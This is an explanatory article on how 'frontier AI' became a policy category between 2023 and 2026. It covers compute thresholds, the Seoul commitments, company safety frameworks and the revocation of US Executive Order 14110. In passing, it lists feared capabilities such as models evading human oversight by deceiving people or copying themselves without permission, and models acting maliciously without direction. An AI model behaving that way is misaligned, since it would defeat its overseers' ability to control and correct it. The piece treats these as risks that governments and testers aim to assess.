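# What happened to "frontier AI" as a policy category, 2024 to 2026

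## What "frontier AI" meant before the Seoul summit

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which governments and developers think might be able to cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The term became common in 2023, but not everyone who used it meant the same thing. By May 2024, when governments and AI companies met in Seoul for the second international summit on AI safety, a British government taskforce and an industry body had put "frontier" in their names, and 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed a declaration on frontier AI.

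### Models and training compute

The models in question are foundation models. A developer trains one on very broad data, and the developer or its customers then adapt it to many different tasks. "General-purpose AI" means much the same but emphasizes the range of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are foundation models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow AI instead, however good it is at that one task.

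The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* explains that a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, with the training procedure correcting the model after its errors. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected material to make it more useful and better behaved. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

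Policymakers care about that number because of scaling laws. As compute and data grow, a model's skill at predicting the next word improves at a rate developers can forecast, and its average score on broad tests tends to rise too. But nobody can reliably forecast which particular abilities a bigger training run will bring, and users have often found abilities that the developer's own tests missed.

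For many language models a short formula gives the compute closely enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its guess, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the network to correct it. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes

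6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. The European Commission's guidelines for developers who have to estimate their training compute (2025) apply it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the example above. The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. With Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for three months. Few organisations can pay for that, which is a large part of why the number appeals to regulators.

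### How the term entered policy in 2023

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before it became a policy category. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) reports a search of news archives that found uses from 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese outlets, where the phrase meant little more than cutting-edge research.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) linked "frontier AI" to danger in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, their white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, applied the term to very capable foundation models that might turn out dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". They did not think any model then in use had such capabilities, but they thought the next generation might. Because nobody would know in advance, they argued that the rules had to apply before anyone had proof. They also argued that developers struggle to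 prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and that a model's capabilities can spread quickly to other people. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and possibly licences.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, applied the term to large machine-learning models that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition, used in practice to decide which companies could join, doesn't mention danger. Read strictly, it also excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced one. The Forum later fixed this with a newer version, quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which compares a model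 with all others that have been in wide deployment for at least twelve months.

The British government then held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The participants, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which described the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also included some narrow AI with harmful capabilities, which Anderljung and colleagues had left to other rules. Because a model only had to match the most advanced ones, the definition covered more than the single leading model. The companies that signed commitments in Seoul six months later used nearly the same wording.

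Critics objected early to the term's origin and effect. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit, complained that OpenAI had coined the term, that ministers had let industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, thought the search for risks that might never exist distracted from inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing and hiring; Making Science Public recorded both complaints. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urged readers to reject the term. The critics were partly right about its origin. The phrase predates OpenAI's use of it, and most of the white paper's 24 authors did not work for AI companies, but three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. On the charge of distraction, Anderljung and colleagues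 had written that the risks of current systems also needed urgent attention, and that frontier rules should be only one part of AI policy. They also conceded that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may drift towards the companies' interests. The governments at Bletchley called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". The term's users therefore did not deny present harms, but the critics' main concern was whether ministers gave those harms enough time.

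### Three ways to draw the line

A relative threshold covers any model that matches or beats the best models of the day. It moves as the technology improves, so no legislature has to amend it, but someone has to decide which tests count and how close to the best a model must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets the distance at a year behind the state of the art. The more serious problem is that a model's rank is a poor guide to its danger. A relative threshold covers the best models even if they are harmless, and it stops covering a dangerous model once enough others have overtaken it.

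A compute threshold replaces the comparison with a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to those above a set value than to those below it. In an appendix to their paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered a threshold of 10^26 operations, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. They liked that a developer can work out the figure before training begins, and that anyone who can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. They also saw that the threshold would become outdated. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for a given performance each year. If that rate held, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with a quarter of the compute, well under the threshold. Someone could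 also take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further until it passed.

Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore rates compute as a very imperfect proxy, though a relatively easy one to measure. Much also depends on where the threshold is set. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that it can be above, at or below the current frontier. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it at 10^26 operations, above every model of the time. The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI with systemic risk", and a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which developers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models and report incidents.

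Defining frontier AI by dangerous capability comes closest to the worry behind the category. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples such as a model that lets a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, one with unprecedented power to attack computer systems, and one that evades human control by deception. But a regulator would have to assess a model's dangers to learn whether the rules on assessing dangers apply to it, and by then the model may already exist. Which capabilities count as dangerous also changes as society's defences improve. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for example as models that use more training compute than any already deployed.

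GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how much these definitions can differ in which models they cover. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the hardware and the length of the training run. In the autumn of 2023, GPT-4 was about as good as any model in public use.

| Line | GPT-4 in autumn 2023 |
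|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds today's best models (Bletchley) | Inside |
| Exceeds the best existing models (Frontier Model Forum, read strictly) | Outside, since it was itself among the best |
| More than 10^25 operations | Inside |
| More than 10^26 operations | Outside |
| Dangerous capability | Outside, on Anderljung and colleagues' view of the models then in use |

GPT-4 no longer meets the Bletchley wording because newer models have long since overtaken it, but it will always be above the 10^25 threshold because its training compute does not change. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that by the end of 2025 a single data center could have repeated GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. Researchers estimate that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, nine months after the Seoul summit,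 according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Better models do not always use more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than it had used for the earlier GPT-4.5.

None of the three approaches has replaced the others. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) still found no agreed definition, and sorted the ones in use into much the same groups.

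### Word, definition and duties

The term "frontier AI", the definition of which models it covers, and the duties of those models' developers can each change independently. In an early example, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and explained the new name by pointing to dangerous capabilities that could threaten public safety. By late October, in its papers for the summit, the government had switched to the relative definition, but it kept the same term and no company's obligations changed.

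The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, argues that terms and definitions can shape what governments put on their agendas and how well they can enforce the resulting law. But before Seoul, the term "frontier AI" came with very light duties. The Bletchley participants agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but set no penalty for neglecting it. A few days earlier, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had listed nine practices for such companies. The most demanding was to set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development if a model reached one before the agreed safeguards were in place. The government required none of the practices, because they were still developing and it thought each company was best placed to judge which ones applied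 to it. It aimed the list only at the few companies at the frontier, since it did not expect those with less risky systems to consider so many measures.

The firmest obligations of the period came from the United States and the EU, which were developing compulsory duties in the same months under other names. The American order used the term "dual-use foundation model", and the EU had its systemic-risk category. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues reviewed what the initiatives of those years had produced, chiefly high-level voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes, and judged it far too small for the problem that governments said they were addressing.

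## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At Bletchley, governments had said that frontier developers bore a particular responsibility for safety, without specifying what that required. In Seoul, the companies promised specific steps. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework, an account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

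Nine of the first 16 signatories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, called the 16 the most significant AI technology companies in the world, which overstated the importance of several of them.

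Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated the list of signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Two other prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

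### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI policy, sets out three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier AI, be accountable for doing so, and let outsiders see how they do it. Five of the eight numbered paragraphs that detail these outcomes come under the first.

Under those five commitments, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close its models are to them. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches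 a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company also commits to keep investing in its ability to do all this.

Suppose a company decides that a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen would pose an intolerable risk. Tests during training then show that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and pays experts to try to get around both. If the experts fail, the company may conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold and release the model. If the experts keep succeeding and nothing else works, the company has to withhold the model and, on a strict reading, stop developing it.

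In this example, the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It should take input from its home government, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. A note requires thresholds to be specific enough for someone to assess whether a model has breached them, but nothing prevents a company from setting them so high that no model will reach them for years.

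The other two outcomes, accountability and transparency, are looser. For accountability, a company commits to assigning roles and resources for carrying out the first five paragraphs. For transparency, it publishes how it is doing so, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. It also explains "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. Companies may later change how they meet the outcomes if they publicly explain why.

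Within days of the commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that he thought this was nearly the best pledge available, short of every company adopting one specific policy. But he noticed that hardly anyone read the existing policies or checked whether companies followed them, and he worried that a company could publish a meaningless one without people noticing. He thought the most important questions were where a company sets its thresholds and whether its safeguards are sufficient, which are hard to settle in a general pledge. He also regretted that the text omitted internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without releasing it.

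### A relative definition for unequal companies

The companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition closely follows the Bletchley wording but omits the narrow AI that governments had included there. The text explicitly limits every reference to models or systems to frontier ones.

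The Commitments therefore combine a relative test with a test of danger. The first compares a model with the best ones to determine whether the Commitments cover it. The second, which each company writes for itself, determines whether the company has to hold the model back. A dangerous model that is well behind the best ones is not covered, so the second test does not apply to it.

The relative definition made little difference to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models were among the best in May 2024. Samsung, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute had no general-purpose model close to the best, so the promises to assess risks and withhold dangerous models, read strictly, applied to nothing they were making at the time. Signing required almost nothing of such companies, and it let the governments announce a longer and more international list.

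The commitments do not specify who decides how close a model must be to the best models to count as frontier AI. A company's model can also stop meeting the definition because a rival releases a more capable one, even though the company's model has not become any safer.

A more charitable reading is that a company that hopes to catch up needs thresholds before its models reach them, and by signing early it agrees to prepare. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI alongside its list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The promise to publish a framework before the French summit also doesn't require a company to have a frontier model already. Being behind was therefore a poor excuse for publishing nothing, though the wording is loose enough that a company might argue otherwise.

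### What governments agreed

Governments also signed their own texts at Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to a Ministerial Statement the next day (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

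Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used "frontier AI" throughout the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) without defining it, but they were more specific about the risks. They wrote that a severe risk could come from a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the French summit.

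The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, called this the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, although the ministers had agreed only to work on proposals. The plan still fitted well with the companies' pledge to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. Thresholds from governments could have given outsiders a standard for judging each company's own.

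No such shared thresholds seem to have followed. The Paris summit took up other priorities, and the main rules since then let each developer set its own thresholds, so a company that promised not to exceed an intolerable level of risk still decides what that level is. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define their own measurable risk tiers, and under California's SB 53, the largest developers must describe the thresholds they use.

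The Seoul Declaration also had an annex on the science of AI safety, signed by the leaders of the ten countries and the EU. Several governments had by then set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. In the annex, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for this work. Possible steps included sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. The annex did not create a body with power over companies or give the institutes the job of checking the companies' frameworks.

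### Who delivered

Three of the 16 original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies before the Seoul summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that August. The other 13 still had to publish one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that 12 companies had done so by May 2025. METR still listed 12 in December 2025.

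| First published a safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Later in 2024 | Magic (before it signed), Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| By May 2025 | Nvidia |
| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original 16 companies produced a framework, as did two of the four that joined later. A more lenient count would reduce the eight in the last row to six, because IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists these two separately from the companies that had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses the stricter count of eight and notes that it includes all three Chinese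 signatories.

xAI took longest to finish. It released a draft in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to complete it, then missed that date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came in August.

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 companies on its public Seoul Commitment Tracker, using 10 February 2025 as the deadline. It graded each company's policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Some of those ten had still published something, including Meta, which released a framework that month, and xAI, which had its draft. The grades are one organisation's opinion, but later reviewers share its complaint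 that even the better policies had vague thresholds.

The most recent count, in the Future of Life Institute's index, covers only seven signatories, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Almost 16 months after the deadline, five had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Mistral's case is odd because it has also signed the EU code of practice, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

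The relative definition may have made the promise easier to ignore for the eight companies in the table's last row, since none of them had one of the world's leading models at the deadline. But Cohere, G42 and Naver didn't have one either, and all three published safety frameworks.

Some companies that published a framework left out part of what they had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood that December. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six companies had both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six are fewer than a third of the 20 companies that had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control.

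### An unenforceable pledge

The obvious criticism of the Commitments is that nobody could enforce them, since they set no penalty and gave no one the job of checking compliance. There was already reason to doubt that goodwill would be enough. Around the Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not yet given the UK's institute that access. When Computer Weekly put this to the British government for *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

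Evidence from a comparable pledge, the eight voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, supports the same conclusion. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was 52%.

Even so, the Seoul pledge almost certainly produced documents that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The best evidence is the timing. Six signatories released a first framework or draft in the month of the deadline. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed expert review, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year. Such a cluster is hard to explain without the summit, although some companies might have written a framework anyway, as Magic did before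 it signed, and companies could see that European regulators were preparing to ask for something similar. The pledge had little force once the deadline passed. Between May and December 2025 no further company joined the list, and the eight that had missed the deadline faced little more than bad grades from a nonprofit.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the study rates what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Comparing the companies with their peers may be more useful. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the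 median, so most could do much better by adopting practices that already exist. The study also found a more serious problem for the Seoul pledge, because the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Even so, publishing a policy, even a weak one, lets critics check whether the company follows it. xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon after it finished its policy, and Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported from company documents that the release violated the policy's terms. In 2026 The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reported that the major developers' commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

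Publishing their pledges did not stop companies from changing them. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both halves of the Seoul promise. The Commitments let companies revise their approach if they explain why, but the promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for competition. The changes are therefore hard to reconcile with what the companies signed, and the pledge gave governments no way to enforce it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

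Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Most of the 12 companies use phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes those commitments hard to violate.

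## What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed

On 30 October 2023, months before the companies made their promises in Seoul, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which legally required American developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Biden's order had regulated models under a different name, and a separate memorandum that did define "frontier AI model" stayed in force until June 2026, so the common account that the frontier category ended in US federal policy the day Trump revoked the order is mostly wrong.

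### A duty to report "dual-use foundation models"

The order's list of definitions, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces, has 33 entries, and none of them defines a "frontier" model. The legal term was "dual-use foundation model". ("Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses.) A model had to meet five conditions:

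- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- The training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data that nobody has labelled.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

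Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition despite having safeguards, so one that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

A definition based on dangerous capability is hard to apply in advance, so Biden based the reporting requirement on the amount of computation used to train a model. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and set interim ones itself. Under the interim conditions, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

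Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The interim limit covered machines in a single data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second between them and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that peak, a training run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. At half the peak it takes a little over three weeks. A cluster of this size needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

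The interim thresholds didn't match the definition very well. A smaller model with dangerous abilities could meet all five conditions and still fall below the reporting threshold, while a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeded it. Developers also had to report a large enough protein model even if it was useful only for proteins, although such a model isn't frontier AI in any ordinary sense.

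A developer above the line had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model fail or misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance for these tests, the requirement covered any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Biden did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, and he set no level of risk at which they had to stop. Companies committed to more on that last point in the Seoul pledge, though nobody could enforce it.

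Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The rules would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

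On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system. Under the draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations or a large computing cluster in the next six months. For example, a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. In each of the seven quarters after a report, the company would have to report any new plans or confirm that it had none.

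The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the work would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used "frontier" in the headline of its press release announcing the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but the rule's definitions covered only dual-use foundation models. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, told clients that people often called such models "frontier AI" colloquially. This usage probably explains why so many people remember the order as a frontier AI rule.

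### The definition in the national security memorandum

Biden formally adopted the term a year after the order, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) of 24 October 2024. The memorandum defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on well-established public benchmarks or in similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities.

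The memorandum's definition is relative, like those of Bletchley and Seoul. "Near" the best is looser than "match or exceed", but the memorandum at least indicated what to measure. It did not mention danger or training compute, so a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could qualify.

The duties attached to the definition fell on government agencies, and no company had to supply a model. The AI Safety Institute, set up inside NIST by the Biden administration, was to be the main point of contact for developers and to lead voluntary safety testing. It was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or build other models with the same dangers. The Energy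 Department was to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model.

This suited the institute, whose director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described its focus as advanced AI, especially frontier models, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed in August 2024 to let the institute examine major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not depend on the compulsory reporting in Biden's order.

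NSM-25 kept the older term alongside the new one. It called for tests of "frontier AI models" and for guidance on the risks of "dual-use foundation models", without explaining how the two groups related. Officials may have thought the groups contained nearly the same models, but the definitions didn't require them to overlap that closely.

### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists 78 actions by the previous president. The AI order is the 59th. The opening paragraphs give reasons for the whole list, which concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but none concerns AI.

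Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and, as the law allowed, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy. They had 180 days to write an AI action plan. The new order did not use the terms "frontier" or "dual-use foundation model".

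Many accounts attribute the revocation to this second order, including the OECD's database of national AI policies (OECD, 2026), which also gives the second order the first order's date. Trump also attributed the revocation to the second order in December 2025, but in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House he had said that Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order. The difference matters a little because the revocation took a day, whereas the measures that agencies had taken under Biden's order needed separate decisions.

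NSM-25 is the best example of a policy that survived the revocation, at least on paper. It was not among the 78 revoked actions, and it remained in place after two reviews. Trump had ordered his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days, and the second order's review also covered NSM-25 because it carried out a section of Executive Order 14110. NSM-25 continued to rely on the revoked order for some of its definitions. It is much less clear whether agencies still acted on it.

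Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, more than 16 months after the revocation of Executive Order 14110, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum calls for making "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff but does not define them. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) described NSM-25 as outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates and made the government dependent on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), replied that the replacement only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

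### Two rules that used 10^26

The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. The bureau had not finished its permanent rule by then, so the January 2024 survey remains the only compulsory data collection recorded in its proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the proposal was still on the bureau's regulatory agenda in September 2025. The listing did not require anyone to report, but it suggests that officials were in no hurry to withdraw the proposal.

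When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended one use of the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers. He did not change the Act or the older order that had delegated those powers to Commerce.

xAI's Grok-3, probably the first model above the compute threshold, came out a month after the revocation. The reporting duty had covered planned and ongoing training, so it may have applied to Grok-3 and other models before their release. But nearly every released model was still below the threshold when Trump abolished the duty, so nobody saw how the system would work once several companies regularly exceeded it.

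In its last week, the Biden administration used the same number in a second, stricter rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered exports. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance mostly due by 15 May. Unless an exception applied, companies needed a licence to export advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights.

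The rule had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule did not control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also did not control closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could also export closed weights to most destinations without a licence.

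The second exception made the fixed threshold partly relative. If a company had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and someone then released a better open-weight model, the closed model would no longer be controlled, although its compute had not changed. This makes some sense, since guarding the weaker model achieves little when anyone can download the stronger one. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also describes the compute threshold itself as adjustable.

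The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in place after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace it. The under secretary in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips the rule covered, had opposed it from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

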